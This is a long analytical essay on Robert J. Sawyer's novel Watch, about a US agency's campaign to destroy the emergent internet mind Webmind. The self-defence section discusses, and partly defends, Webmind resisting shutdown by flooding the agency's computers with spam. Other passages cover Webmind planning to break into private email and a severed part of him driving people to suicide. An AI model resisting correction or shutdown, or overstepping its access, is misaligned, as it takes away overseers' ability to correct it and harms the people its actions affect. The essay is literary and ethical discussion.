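# Robert J. Sawyer's novel Watch and its government campaign to destroy an internet mind

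## The novel, its characters and the mind at its centre

*Watch* is a science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Robert J. Sawyer, the second in his WWW trilogy, after *Wake* (2009) and before *Wonder* (2011). In the novel, a mind called Webmind arises by accident on the World Wide Web. A secret division of the US National Security Agency tries to destroy it, while a sixteen-year-old girl and her family take its side. The division, which is fictional, is called WATCH, short for Web Activity Threat Containment Headquarters.

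Ace published *Watch* in the United States on 6 April 2010, Viking Canada published it the same month, and Gollancz published it in Britain in May. According to his publisher Penguin Random House, Sawyer is one of only seven writers to have won the Hugo, the Nebula and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award for best science fiction novel. *Watch* won the Aurora, Canada's leading science fiction prize, for best English-language novel. Locus' *2011 Aurora Award Winners* (2011) dates the ceremony to 20 November 2011. The other two volumes also won the award, in consecutive years, according to File 770's *2012 Aurora Award Winners* (2012). Sawyer's own page for *Watch* also lists the Hal Clement Award for the best young-adult book of 2010 and shortlistings for the Audie, the Sunburst and the CAA Fiction Award.

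The three volumes tell one continuous story that lasts a few weeks. Alex Hutchinson of *The Walrus*, quoted in Sawyer's *Review Excerpts* for *Wonder*, dates it to the autumn of 2012. A blog entry in chapter 6 of *Watch*, dated Saturday 6 October and written a month before a presidential election, is consistent with this. The first nine chapters, which Sawyer (2010) put online in full in *Opening Chapters*, cover less than a day. In that time WATCH notices Webmind, calls in an expert and urges the Secretary of State to have him killed.

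Each of those chapters opens with a passage narrated by Webmind in the first person, then returns to the human characters in the third. The reader therefore knows from the first page what Webmind wants and whom he likes, while nobody at WATCH does.

### What happens in *Wake*

Caitlin Decter is fifteen, brilliant at mathematics and blind from birth, and her family has just moved from Austin, Texas, to Waterloo, Ontario. Her retinas respond to light but encode the signals in a form her brain cannot interpret. Masayuki Kuroda, an information theorist in Tokyo, offers a remedy, which *Novel Synopsis* (Sawyer, 2009) describes. An implant on her left optic nerve sends the garbled signals to a pocket computer. The computer corrects them and sends them back to the implant, which passes them on to the nerve. Caitlin calls the computer her eyePod. Kuroda also has it copy her visual signal to his server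 in Tokyo so that he can work out why she still cannot see.

The first things she sees are lights and coloured lines, which appear while the eyePod is downloading new software. They match nothing in the room, and she works out that they are the Web itself, with websites shown as circles and links as lines. Kuroda's explanation is that her unused visual cortex has spent years helping her find her way around online. She gains ordinary sight later, during a chemistry class.

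Meanwhile the Chinese government kills 10,000 peasants in Shanxi province to contain an outbreak of bird flu, and cuts the country's telephone and internet links to keep out foreign accounts of the killings. A consciousness has already begun to form in the Web's infrastructure, and the cut splits it in two. Hackers open small holes in the barrier, and the two halves start to affect each other through them. Contact with something other than itself makes the young mind aware that it exists. When China reconnects, the halves merge into a single mind, much more intelligent than before.

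The mind comes across the signal from Caitlin's eyePod and begins to see what she sees. Caitlin has never seen print, so she is practising her letters on a children's literacy website, and the mind follows along, believing the lessons are meant for it. Kuroda then finds the string APPLEBALLCATDOGEGGFROG, an echo of her exercises, in the data coming back to her. Caitlin begins to teach the mind deliberately, with Annie Sullivan and Helen Keller as her model. She shows it what a link is and leads it to Cyc, a database of common-sense facts, then to a dictionary, Wikipedia and the public-domain books of Project Gutenberg. She tells no one, which leaves one teenager solely responsible for educating the most powerful mind on the planet, and Sawyer allows in his synopsis that she may be naive. *Wake* ends with the two of them chatting by instant messenger.

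### What Webmind consists of

Data crosses the internet in packets, small parcels that routers pass along from one to the next. Each packet carries a counter, its "time to live". Every router lowers the counter by one, and when it reaches zero the packet is discarded by the router that holds it, which keeps strays from circling for ever. A review of the trilogy, Logos con carne's *Sawyer*, sets out how the novels get from there to a mind:

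1. Buggy software corrupts the counter in some packets, so that they never expire. Over the years billions of these lost packets build up and go on bouncing around the network.
2. A packet also carries a checksum, a number that lets a router detect damage. In the novels the checksum of a lost packet changes at every node it passes through, and so flips between even and odd. The packet now behaves like a bit, with two possible states.
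3. Together the flipping packets form a cellular automaton, and the automaton computes a mind.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state by a simple rule that depends on its neighbours. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules can produce shapes that travel and multiply, and with the right starting pattern the grid can carry out any computation a computer can. Caitlin sees Webmind's version as a shimmering checkerboard behind the links of the Web.

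The packets, counters, checksums and automata are all real, but Sawyer invented the mind and the mechanism that joins them. The mechanism has a gap, because each cell in a cellular automaton has to respond to its neighbours, while a packet that flips whenever it passes a router responds only to its own journey. The characters do not know the rule either; in chapter 4 Webmind remarks that nobody has yet found the formula behind his consciousness. This ignorance helps the plot, because without understanding Webmind's physical basis, WATCH cannot attack him and Caitlin could not repair him.

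The evidence that the checkerboard is thinking comes from Shannon entropy. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the entropy of a source of symbols as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th symbol. The result is the average uncertainty about the next symbol, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a source that always sends the same letter has an entropy of zero. Second-order entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the previous symbol is known, third-order entropy is what remains once the previous two are known, and so on. For example, someone who has read "elephan" can be almost certain that the next letter is "t".

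The novel uses the order as a score for how complex a signal is. According to the narration, English and most other languages reach the eighth or ninth order. Caitlin's father found only second-order structure when he first analysed the checkerboard. Caitlin repeats the analysis over several days and gets the third order, the fourth, the eighth and ninth, and finally 16.4, which Sawyer's synopsis describes as double the sophistication of human beings. This is a loose use of the mathematics, because an order is a count of symbols and so must be a whole number, and structure that extends a long way through a signal does not show that the sender is clever. The score still works well enough as a plot device, because it climbs past the human level.

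### What he can and cannot do when *Watch* opens

Caitlin tells her parents about Webmind on the evening before her sixteenth birthday. The score does not persuade them, and they suspect that Webmind is an online con artist, so her father sends it four test messages from her keyboard.

In the first message, the inner letters of most words are scrambled. It is a threat to break off contact unless Webmind names the president within four seconds. Webmind doesn't understand it and begs the sender's pardon. Asked next how many non-English words the message contained, he immediately and correctly answers "twenty"; most people would spot about half. The third message contains three convoluted questions about who knew that who knew what, and he answers them all correctly without a pause. The fourth replaces ordinary words with others that sound like them, and again he doesn't understand. His failures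 are as much a sign as his successes that he is not a human impostor, because a human would have read the scrambled text easily.

Webmind can read plain text and web pages, and has read all of Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, so he uses words like "hitherto" and "betwixt". He cannot decode images, sound or video. He can find a page about the Apollo 8 astronauts' photographs of Earth, but cannot see the photographs. He sees the physical world only through the signal from Caitlin's left eye, which he loses when she switches off the eyePod to sleep. When her mother asks why he does not look up the decoding methods, Caitlin replies that he is not a computer program and has no computing resources of his own. She adds that she could look up every formula in optics and still need glasses. Webmind also cannot open her password-protected email, and he can follow only one link at a time.

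These limits do not last, and Webmind grows at a rate that would alarm anyone. Overnight Kuroda writes converters that turn still images into the format of Caitlin's visual signal, and Webmind, with time to spare, learns Japanese. On Saturday morning Webmind works out how to hold links to two websites at once, then three. When he opens ten more, facts about pyramids, pandas and Gandhi run together into nonsense and his sense of self dissolves. At WATCH, an analyst bursts in to report that the AI has hung.

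It is Caitlin who settles on "he". She decides in chapter 8 that the word "it" is feeding her parents' fears.

### The characters and the plot

Caitlin is Webmind's teacher and first friend, and she insists from the start that he is not dangerous. Her father, Malcolm Decter, is a theoretical physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Waterloo who is autistic and says little. Her mother, Barbara, has a doctorate in economics and specialises in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Barbara is the first in the family to ask what happens if Caitlin is wrong. Dr Kuroda shares her doubt but helps anyway.

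On the government's side, Tony Moretti supervises the WATCH control room in Alexandria, Virginia. Shelton Halleck, an analyst, notices that something untraceable is copying the signal from Caitlin's eye and sending data back to her. Colonel Peyton Hume, an Air Force specialist in artificial intelligence with a doctorate from MIT, worked on the study behind the Pandora protocol, the fictional policy under which the military must isolate an emergent intelligence at once or destroy it. None of the three is wicked. SFScope's *How do you know it isn't happening right now?* (2010) describes the WATCH staff as doing a job they think necessary, and Eric Volmers of *The Calgary Herald*, quoted in Sawyer's *Review Excerpts*, sees Hume as a villain only from *Wonder* onwards.

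A subplot set in San Diego follows Hobo, a chimpanzee-bonobo hybrid who uses sign language and paints portraits. A zoo in Georgia wants to sterilise him.

*Watch* begins moments after *Wake* ends. Caitlin tells her parents about Webmind, Malcolm's tests convince them, and Kuroda joins them and teaches Webmind to see pictures and then video. By then WATCH has intercepted the family's messages, and Hume presses for Webmind's immediate destruction while Moretti and the Secretary of State hold back. According to *WWW : WATCH by Robert J. Sawyer* (Wilkes, 2010), Caitlin teaches Webmind right from wrong as the agency closes in, and urges him to step in when he sees people harming themselves or one another. She also falls for a boy whom others do not find handsome, having grown up without seeing what handsome is supposed to look like. Webmind meets Hobo. The government tries to shut Webmind down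 and fails, as a reader's review of *Wonder* on LibraryCat recalls. Webmind announces himself to humanity and rids the world of spam as a token of goodwill. Hume still wants him destroyed and tries again in *Wonder*.

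## Why the government decides to kill Webmind

WATCH finds Webmind while looking for a spy. On the Friday the novel opens, Shelton Halleck shows his supervisor, Tony Moretti, a stream of data that isn't in any standard computer format. Halleck has identified it as human vision by matching it to a journal article by Kuroda on how the retina encodes what it sees. He then found a newspaper story about a blind girl in Canada who had gained her sight. Moretti is only mildly interested that her eye is sending pictures to Tokyo. But somebody is also copying the pictures on the way and sending data back to her in the same format, and Halleck cannot find an address for whoever it is with his tracing tools.

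The two men see no strategic value in what a schoolgirl looks at, but her father works at the Perimeter Institute with Amir Hameed, who recruited him and used to be in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Caitlin has left her friends behind in Texas and was a bit of an outcast even there. Moretti thinks that makes her easy to compromise, and they begin to suspect her of spying on her father's colleagues. Their theory is reasonable but completely wrong, and that same evening Caitlin's mother, Barbara Decter, comes up with a similar one, that a con artist has targeted Caitlin because she is brilliant and does not fit in. The Decters had earlier feared that the patterns in the background of the Web were an NSA operation.

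WATCH's programmers turn the signal into pictures, which show a school day with lunch in the cafeteria and some lip-read small talk. Another analyst, Aiesha Emerson, makes the breakthrough. She reasons that text messages will be easier to trace than video, and looks for any that Caitlin has exchanged with the same party. At first she studies only the messages' routing, but then she reads their contents.

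### The chat log

Emerson has found the record of Malcolm Decter's four tests. Malcolm used two approaches to find out whether a human being was at the other end.

Webmind failed two of the tests, the scrambled message and the one full of sound-alikes (such as "cereal Keller" for "serial killer"), though both are easy for people. Like Caitlin, who could not make sense of the scrambled message either, he reads one character at a time instead of taking in whole words. An impostor could have failed on purpose, but would have had only four seconds to realise that this was the right move.

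The other two tests are hard for people, and Webmind passes them at once. He counts the misspelt words faster than anyone could start a spell-checker. Malcolm uses the nested questions, on the pattern of "I knew that she knew that you knew", to check Caitlin's claim about the entropy score, and he thinks nobody could follow them without drawing a diagram. When Barbara asks whether the answers are right, Malcolm says he thinks so.

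In the few lines of the log that follow the tests, Caitlin writes that her parents are worried about how the public will react and that they should all be discreet, and Webmind replies that he is guided by her judgement. An intelligence agency could take this as deference to a child or as a pact to keep a secret, but nobody in the control room remarks on the exchange. They notice instead that the odd questions look like Turing tests, and Moretti sends for an expert in artificial intelligence.

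### Hume changes his mind

Colonel Peyton Hume is forty-nine and has spent twenty years in the Air Force. He earned his doctorate under Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and specialises in military expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules.

Hume at first sees nothing to worry about. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's. Webmind failed this test, Hume says, so Malcolm has proved it is just a computer. He argues that it can no more be conscious than a cash register can, since all any computer does is add and subtract.

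Malcolm had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same four exchanges because he wanted to rule out a human fraud, and Webmind's failure helped him do that. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, makes the same point about the scene. Hume wants to know whether there is a mind there at all, and failing the test is weak evidence on that question. Turing meant his test as a way to recognise intelligence in a machine that passes, and he allowed in the same paper that a machine might think very differently from a person. At the start of chapter 5, Webmind reflects that the tests have shown he is alien, but that he and the Decters are kin because they all think.

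Halleck then asks Hume to suppose that Webmind is not a program. The messages come from no particular computer, and Halleck believes that a consciousness has arisen out of the Web's infrastructure. Hume rereads the log and says "maybe". A few lines later he tells Moretti to shut it down. He reasons that if nobody programmed it, nobody knows how it works, and that nobody can predict what a mind will do, whereas a computer only does arithmetic.

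Hume changes his mind very quickly and on very little evidence. Halleck has added only a failed trace and a hunch, and although the hunch is right, a skilled human intruder could also have made the trace fail. The change is also ethically strange. Hume could have switched Webmind off with a clear conscience while he believed it had no inner life, but he starts calling for its death only once he thinks it may be a mind, and he doesn't stop to question this. Sawyer draws attention to the problem by opening Chapter 8 with Webmind, who argues that anything that chooses must have preferences, even a bacterium or a chess program, and says he is certain that he likes Caitlin. The scene then cuts to Moretti repeating Hume's words, "Kill the damn thing?"

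### The Pandora protocol

Hume is following a working policy that the Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted in 2003, based on a 2001 DARPA study of emergent artificial intelligence. Sawyer invented the study, but DARPA is a real Pentagon research agency. Few characters have read the study. Emerson's password does not open the file, so Moretti has to use his own, and he doubts that the president knows what is in it.

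Hume sends them to the last page before the index. The reasoning there is that an emergent intelligence will probably become more sophisticated from moment to moment, so it may soon be beyond anyone's power to contain. Therefore, if "absolute isolation" is not possible immediately, "terminating the intelligence is the only safe option".

The policy puts containment first, but the words "absolute" and "immediately" all but rule it out. A mind confined to one machine in a locked laboratory might meet the condition, but one that arises on the internet can reach the world's websites before anybody notices it, and Hume grants that containing it would be nearly impossible. For Webmind, the policy therefore amounts to an order to kill. According to SFScope, there are "very good and logical reasons" for the order, but it is much easier to give than to carry out. Hume has no ready method when Moretti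 asks for one.

Hume also cites a second study, by the think tank RAND, that reached the same conclusion. But he was a consultant on the first study, and he says his group commissioned the second, so their agreement is weaker support than he makes it sound.

### The argument for acting at once

Hume makes his case in bits, to Moretti and then to the Secretary of State. Put together, it goes like this:

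1. Nobody can outthink a mind cleverer than their own.
2. An emergent intelligence grows cleverer very fast, perhaps exponentially, and will soon overtake us.
3. Even if it is kind now, it may not stay kind.
4. So anyone who wants to be able to stop it must do so now, whether or not it has done any harm.

Hume is wrong to call the first premise true by definition, because weaker players can beat stronger ones when they start with enough of an advantage. Humanity has an advantage because it runs the machines that Webmind depends on. But such an advantage shrinks as the other side improves, and Hume needs only this weaker claim. Timing is the bigger problem for him. Before WATCH read any of the chat, Caitlin had measured Webmind's entropy score at roughly double the human level, which Hume doesn't know. If the score means what Sawyer intends, it was already too late to act safely, and the first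 premise becomes a reason not to attack Webmind.

The second premise is a guess, and Malcolm makes a different one when he talks to Barbara in bed that night. He says most early versions of software crash, even when teams of programmers have worked on them, so a mind that arose by accident may well be gone by morning. He is very nearly right. Hume is telling the Secretary that there is no time to spare when Halleck arrives and reports that the AI has hung.

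The third premise is much harder to dismiss, and Hume is not the only one who holds it. Barbara told Caitlin on Friday evening that even if Webmind was not dangerous yet, he might become so. She wanted to inform the authorities and later, in private, to have more people study him, but she did not suggest killing him. Caitlin agrees with Hume that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle, and concludes that they might as well make friends with it.

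Events in *Wonder* give the premise some support. Shelf Reflections' *[Book review] WWW* (2011) recalls the characters' worry that a mind able to abolish spam could abolish anything else it disapproved of. In the climax, Webmind deposes the Chinese government, which the review treats as confirming that worry. According to TV Tropes, however, Hume finally accepts that Webmind means well after it deposes the government.

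Sawyer does not dismiss Hume's fear in general. Asked in the Lightspeed interview *Robert J. Sawyer* whether any future artificial intelligence would be benign, he replied that it would be foolish to think so. The protocol covers every emergent mind that might appear, so it could be a sensible policy even if Hume is wrong about Webmind.

### Moretti, the Secretary of State and the dissenters

Moretti objects that Webmind has so far only chatted pleasantly with a teenage girl. Hume answers that Moretti cannot know that this is all it has done. Hume is right, but he could give the same answer to any record of good behaviour, however long. Moretti does not press the point. He says the decision is not his, has his communications officer call the Pentagon and the White House, and asks Halleck for a target.

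The president is campaigning a month before the election, so the call goes to the Secretary of State, who is in Milan. She orders the two men to leave the control room because the nineteen analysts there have too low a clearance. Then she asks the best question in these nine chapters, which is whether anybody on the DARPA team disagreed.

Some people argued for another approach. Hume tells her that there are always many viewpoints, that none of these people could guarantee security, and that the group settled on "better safe than sorry". He does not tell her what the other approaches were. By his account, the dissenters lost because they had to guarantee that their way was safe. Nobody seems to have asked the majority to guarantee that a mind spread across the internet could be killed, or that trying would be harmless. Neither side could have given a guarantee, so the side that did not have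 to give one was bound to win.

The Secretary worries about the diplomatic consequences. She is in Milan to meet allies, some of whom want the president to act against China for killing 10,000 people in Shanxi. Hume interrupts to say that China did the right thing, because it faced a strain of bird flu that passed easily between people and did not hesitate to eliminate a possible threat to all of humanity. The Secretary replies that editorials and blogs are calling on Washington to condemn the killings, and that Washington might itself face censure if the public learned it had destroyed Webmind. Hume answers that if the government ignores the protocol, nobody may be left free to censure it.

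Hume's comparison with China doesn't help his argument. In Shanxi, the government killed peasants to contain a virus, whereas Webmind would be both the threat and the victim. The virus was also known to be deadly, while Webmind has harmed nobody that Hume can name. Hume may mean that a government willing to kill thousands of people to prevent a catastrophe should have little hesitation about destroying one machine mind, but this will persuade only someone who already approves of the massacre. Sawyer is a little unfair to Hume's position here, since a person could accept all four of Hume's premises and still be appalled by what happened in Shanxi.

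The Secretary notes Hume's views without saying he is wrong, and tells the men to take no rash action until the president has weighed his options. In these chapters, nobody on the government's side asks whether Webmind has any claim to go on living.

### Better safe than sorry

Chapter 6, in which Hume produces the protocol, also contains a small defence of his way of thinking. Caitlin has just got a well-known probability puzzle wrong and wonders why people are so bad at such puzzles. She reflects that on the African savanna, people who took every movement in the grass for a lion tended to survive. Being wrong nine times in ten did them little harm, whereas missing one lion would have killed them. This reasoning works because running away does little harm and does not make lions more dangerous, but neither is obviously true of an attack on Webmind.

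Some illustrative numbers, which do not come from the novel, show how much this matters. Let a friendly Webmind be worth +5 to humanity, a hostile one −1,000 and a dead one 0, and put the chance of hostility at 1%. Leaving him alone is then worth

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −5.05.

That is less than 0, so Hume is right so far. If an attempt to kill Webmind is certain to succeed, it is the better choice, even though he is 99% likely to be friendly. The same holds for any chance of hostility above about 0.5%.

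WATCH does not have a certain kill, however. Suppose that a failed attack raises the chance of hostility to 5%. A Webmind who survives one is then worth

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −45.25.

If the attack succeeds with probability s, its expected value is (1 − s) × (−45.25). This is better than −5.05, the expected value of leaving Webmind alone, only when s is more than about 0.89.

However bad the catastrophe would be, the attack still needs a better than 80% chance of success, because failure makes the catastrophe five times as likely. The required success rate depends far more on how much a failed attack provokes Webmind. If failure only doubled the chance of hostility, to 2%, a success rate of about 67% would be enough.

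*Wonder* gives a reason to expect the chance to rise. *Through a glass, brightly* (Matthews, 2014) quotes a passage in which Webmind considers what deleting him would involve. He expects that removing all his packets would take days, if not months. His higher faculties would go first, leaving something "primal and petty", and the whole world would suffer. Webmind has an interest in discouraging an attack, but events in the novel lend his claim some support. By then China has cut its network off again, and the smaller part of him trapped behind the barrier has lost its compassion and tormented people. If he is right, even an attack that eventually succeeds passes through a dangerous stage, and scoring a dead Webmind at 0 makes Hume's case look stronger than it is.

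That 0 also leaves out the harm to Webmind himself, since it counts his death only as the loss of the good he would have done for humanity. If that harm is counted as a loss of 6 on the same scale, slightly more than the benefit a friendly Webmind brings, leaving him alone becomes better than even a certain kill.

### Hume as a villain

Reviewers disagree about how bad the people behind this decision are. Fantasy Literature's *WWW* divides the cast of *Watch* into good guys (Caitlin and her family) and bad guys (the government agencies). SciFiNow's *Book review* finds WATCH neither wholly evil nor totally altruistic and considers the balance of the characters the book's strong point. Logos con carne calls Hume the closest thing the trilogy has to a "Bad Guy", but says he sincerely believes that the protocol is right. *AE: The Canadian Science Fiction Review*, quoted in *Review Excerpts*,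 sees no villains in the trilogy, human or artificial.

Reviewers disagree about Hume partly because they have different books in mind. In the opening chapters of *Watch*, he goes through the proper channels. He asks for the Pentagon and the president, and he admits to the Secretary that there were dissenters, even though a denial might have served him better. His approval of the Shanxi killings is chilling, but he acts openly. By *Wonder* (2011), according to the publisher's synopsis on 49th Shelf, he has turned to the hacker underground for help. TV Tropes likens him to Javert, the policeman in *Les Misérables* who cannot stop hunting a reformed convict, and notes that Hume keeps pursuing Webmind even after it has cured cancer.

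Hume may also be too thinly drawn to bear much blame. *Posthuman in Waterloo* (2013), a review in *Canadian Literature*, places the trilogy in a tradition where "simple characters discuss big ideas", and criticizes Sawyer for introducing minor figures by formula, with a name, a short physical description and a trait or two. Sawyer gives Hume red hair, freckles, a dossier and one conviction. The only hint that Hume struggled to reach that conviction is the deep breath he takes before he tells the Secretary about the colleagues who disagreed.

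## How the shutdown is attempted and why it fails

In chapter 8 of *Watch*, Tony Moretti asks Hume how to kill an artificial intelligence. Hume says that if it lived on a server in some building, he would cut the building's power and communications lines. But Webmind runs on the infrastructure of the Web, which has no centre and therefore no single off switch. WATCH has to find out what Webmind physically consists of before it can attack him, and Moretti wants "something we can hit". Halleck has everyone on the sixth floor working on the problem, but they have found nothing. He can report only that Webmind's messages turn into ordinary web traffic at some point but do not start out that way.

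Logos con carne points out that the internet's designers set out to build a network without an off switch. According to the same review, the Pandora protocol would tolerate an AI with an incorruptible and easily accessible off switch.

One crude way to kill him is to shut down the whole internet. Logos con carne describes him as more fragile than humanity because he would not survive an infrastructure collapse that people could live through. Nobody at WATCH suggests a shutdown in the opening chapters, presumably because nearly every country would have to agree to it and all of them would suffer. A partial shutdown has also backfired before. China's disconnection, the only large one before *Watch* begins, helped to wake him up.

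### The Decters' containment

Caitlin's family has been trying to contain Webmind since Friday evening, though much more gently. They keep him secret, decide who may talk to him, and give him something to do at night.

The Decters keep Webmind secret to protect him. Caitlin expects hackers to try to bring him down for the glory as soon as they hear of him, and she guesses he is fragile and has no defences. When Barbara proposes telling the authorities, Malcolm asks which ones. He doesn't trust the CIA, the NSA or Homeland Security, and he says nobody has authority over this. The secret is lost before the night is over because WATCH is already reading the family's messages. SFScope notes that the Decters, as Americans living in Canada, are exposed to two governments.

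Around midnight, Caitlin thinks of giving Webmind work. Her six hours of sleep will be a very long time for him, and she worries about what he, or the world, might be like by morning. She thinks they need to keep him in their control. He has already emailed her to ask whether Kuroda might help him make sense of pictures, sound and video. She picks that job to keep him out of trouble, though it will greatly increase what he can do.

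Kuroda asks the family whether they have considered if this is wise, and when Caitlin admits that she taught Webmind to surf the Web, he says he is not sure that was prudent. Caitlin replies that it is too late to hide humanity's worst side from Webmind, who has already read about the Holocaust, slavery and the rest. Kuroda starts to say that they could still do something, but she cuts him off and asks how anyone would shut Webmind down, since they have only vague guesses about what started him and no idea how to stop him. Hume will be in the same position a few hours later. Caitlin adds that refusing Webmind's first request would be a poor start to the relationship.

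Kuroda is silent for six seconds and then agrees. He also asks to deal with Webmind directly, so Caitlin helps him set up his own chat session. Then the Decters go to bed.

Kuroda writes the image converters overnight and runs them on his own servers, so he could switch off the ability they give Webmind. He had already nearly blinded Webmind without knowing it. While staying with the Decters, he tried to stop copying Caitlin's visual signal to Tokyo, the stream through which Webmind sees, and gave up only because she stormed out of the dining room. Neither he nor the family considers keeping these switches in reserve, although blinding Webmind would have been a far milder precaution than killing him.

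The work leaves him time to read everything Caitlin has ever posted in public while he waits for Kuroda to type. When he finds that her email is password-protected, he calls this "a nettlesome situation" and resolves to do something about it. Later in the novel he can crack any password and read everyone's email, according to the audiobook synopsis on the bookseller Powell's website.

On Saturday morning Caitlin and her mother, Barbara, chat with Webmind at the same time from two computers. He asks Barbara why her first marriage failed, but the two conversations still don't keep him busy enough. According to Wilkes, his growth and curiosity keep the Decters and Kuroda occupied with instant messages while the agency closes in.

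None of this limits where Webmind can go. The time to limit him was during *Wake*, when he saw only through Caitlin's eye and did not know how to follow a link. Caitlin was then the only person who knew he existed, and she was teaching him. The Pandora protocol was already in force, but the military apparently had no way to detect when it applied.

### The crash in chapter 9

That same morning, Webmind's boredom causes the crash that Malcolm half expected. Human replies are very slow by Webmind's standards, so he decides to save time by visiting several websites at once. At first, each new link breaks the previous one. When he finally keeps two open, he feels so strange that he drops both.

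He assumes this is a temporary adjustment and tries again with Amazon and CNN. This goes well, and he enjoys the coincidence of finding the same politician on both sites. A third link, to Flickr, makes him woozy but exhilarated. Then he opens ten more at once, and his sense of self dissolves, which he compares to the time before he was conscious.

Sawyer gives no technical reason why thirteen links are too many, but the episode fits Webmind's origin. In *Wake* he became aware of himself through contact with something that was not him, and here so much comes in from outside that he can no longer tell where he ends.

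WATCH has no part in the crash, and its analysts do not know why Webmind has hung. The crash undermines Hume's picture of a mind that grows steadily past all control, since Webmind caused it himself during an ordinary morning. It also confirms Caitlin's guess that he is fragile. Anyone who understood what had happened would know that they could hurt him by giving him more than he can take in. He recovers, and he must eventually learn to be in several places at once, because TV Tropes describes the later Webmind as able to do so.

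### The wipe and the flood of spam

According to the synopsis on Powell's site, Caitlin discovers that WATCH is on to them and decides that the best way to protect Webmind is to show the world that he means well, by having him rid the internet of spam. But her boyfriend, Matt, accidentally reveals the secret of Webmind's structure to WATCH.

A teenager's slip gives Moretti the target that a floor of government programmers had failed to find. Webmind's best protection had been that the government didn't know what to attack, and each new friend made that secret harder to keep. The Decters could have let fewer people in on it only by leaving Webmind lonelier and with even less to do.

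With this information the government tries to wipe Webmind out. Neither the synopsis nor the reviews explain how the deletion was supposed to work, but his structure suggests one possibility. He consists of packets whose counters never run out, so anyone who could recognise those packets could, in principle, program routers to discard them. However, thousands of separate companies and institutions run the world's routers, and WATCH controls few of them. In *Wonder*, Webmind estimates that removing all his packets would take days if not months, which would give him time to respond.

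Webmind responds with Caitlin's help. She goes into webspace, the view of the Web's structure that her eyePod gives her, and together they redirect billions of spam messages to WATCH's computers. Webmind had intercepted the messages as a favour to the world.

Network engineers call this kind of attack a denial of service. When messages arrive faster than a computer can process them, a backlog grows and legitimate work has to wait behind the junk. If WATCH's machines could process, for example, 10,000 messages a second, each billion messages would keep them busy for nearly 28 hours. Webmind suffered the same kind of failure in chapter 9.

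The spam flood jams computers, but WATCH still knows the secret of Webmind's structure when the spam runs out. Caitlin understands that they have "only bought a little time".

### Was it self-defence?

Before the wipe, the government's only objection to Webmind was what he might become. The government's wipe provoked him into disabling the computers of an American security agency, which is close to what Hume had predicted.

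His resistance alone is poor evidence about his character, because any mind, kind or cruel, must survive to do what it wants and would probably fight back. His methods are more informative. He jammed machines, and no synopsis or review mentions anybody being hurt.

The story encourages readers to see this as self-defence. According to Fantasy Literature, *Watch* has a more traditional structure than *Wake*, with government agencies that take "the only action governments take" in such stories and look for a way to kill the newcomer. Powell's goes further and calls the government "the real Big Brother". There is a decent argument for self-defence, since Webmind faced death without a hearing for something he had not done, and he used a weapon that did not kill.

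The flood presumably also stopped WATCH's security work, a harm the synopsis leaves out. WATCH violates civil liberties, but it also monitors terrorists. When the novel opens, Moretti is typing a sentence about al-Qaeda's weak spot, and the analysts in his front row are following the crisis in China. Webmind and a sixteen-year-old who had known him for days decided that interrupting this work was acceptable.

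Anthropic takes nearly the opposite position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude, during the current phase of AI development, to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over even its other ethical aims, because present models may be mistaken or have flawed values. By that standard, Webmind should not have flooded WATCH, however sure he was of his own goodness, unless a secret agency's attempt to delete him doesn't count as "appropriate" oversight.

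### Hume's campaign in *Wonder*

By the third novel, Webmind has gone public. A reviewer for *Prairie Dog*, quoted in *Review Excerpts*, observes that Webmind may be impossible to stop, whether or not he means well. Hume still tries to stop him, with the hackers he has recruited.

Two reviews on LibraryCat disagree about whether Hume has permission. In one, the president uses executive power to let him apply any force necessary. In the other, Hume pleads with the president, nobody listens, and he acts on his own. If Hume is carrying out an elected president's order, he may be wrong about Webmind, but the decision is not his alone. He has no such excuse if he hires criminals after the president has turned him down.

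The first of these reviews also describes the plan to overwhelm Webmind and tear away his self-awareness. He did roughly the same thing to himself in chapter 9 and then, with Caitlin, to WATCH.

The plan goes wrong when the hackers start disappearing around the world, according to *Posthuman in Waterloo*. The synopsis on the library lending service OverDrive raises the suspicion that Webmind is killing them before they can strike. The government's campaign has given him a motive, and Hume believes he is doing it. When Hume is captured, he assumes that Webmind wants him dead, and Webmind replies that if he wanted that, Hume would be dead already. TV Tropes, which recounts the scene, finds the reply unthreatening because Webmind is clearly benevolent. The same page credits the fall of the Chinese government to Webmind and "a group of hackers", which hints that at least some of the missing hackers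 may have joined him.

China has its own plan to eliminate Webmind. Kuroda unwittingly helps with it by adapting his implant technology so that a paraplegic Chinese blogger known as Sinanthropus, who has a part in the plan, can walk again.

China manages to injure Webmind when its renewed firewall cuts off part of him. Enraged at humanity for wounding it, the severed part drives people to suicide in revenge. After the two parts rejoin, Webmind is horrified and vows to make amends. The episode should worry his friends as well as his attackers, because the severed part lost his kindness, and an earthquake or a ship's anchor can accidentally cut a country's cables.

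## Whether Webmind should be trusted

Nobody in the trilogy can look inside Webmind and check what he wants, so his friends have to base their case for trusting him on how Caitlin raised him, how he came to exist, what he stands to gain from people and what he has done so far. Each gives some reason to trust him, though less than Caitlin thinks.

### Upbringing

In chapter 4 of *Watch*, Caitlin quarrels with her mother, Barbara, who says Webmind might become dangerous. When Caitlin demands to know why, Barbara can only cite *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Caitlin replies that those are just movies and that Barbara doesn't know it will turn out that way. Barbara says sharply that Caitlin doesn't know it won't. Caitlin then makes her first real argument, that Webmind is far more likely to become peaceful and kind with the Decters as his mentors than with soldiers or spies trying to control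 him. Barbara thinks for fifteen seconds and calls her "a very wise young lady".

Barbara concedes too easily. Caitlin's comparison of two sets of teachers is a good reason to keep WATCH away from Webmind. But if kind mentors gave him a 60% chance of turning out well and spies gave him 20%, Caitlin would be right that the mentors were better, and her mother would still have good reason to worry. Barbara sleeps badly that night, and when Caitlin insists again the next morning that Webmind isn't dangerous, Malcolm, rather than Barbara, answers that they don't know that.

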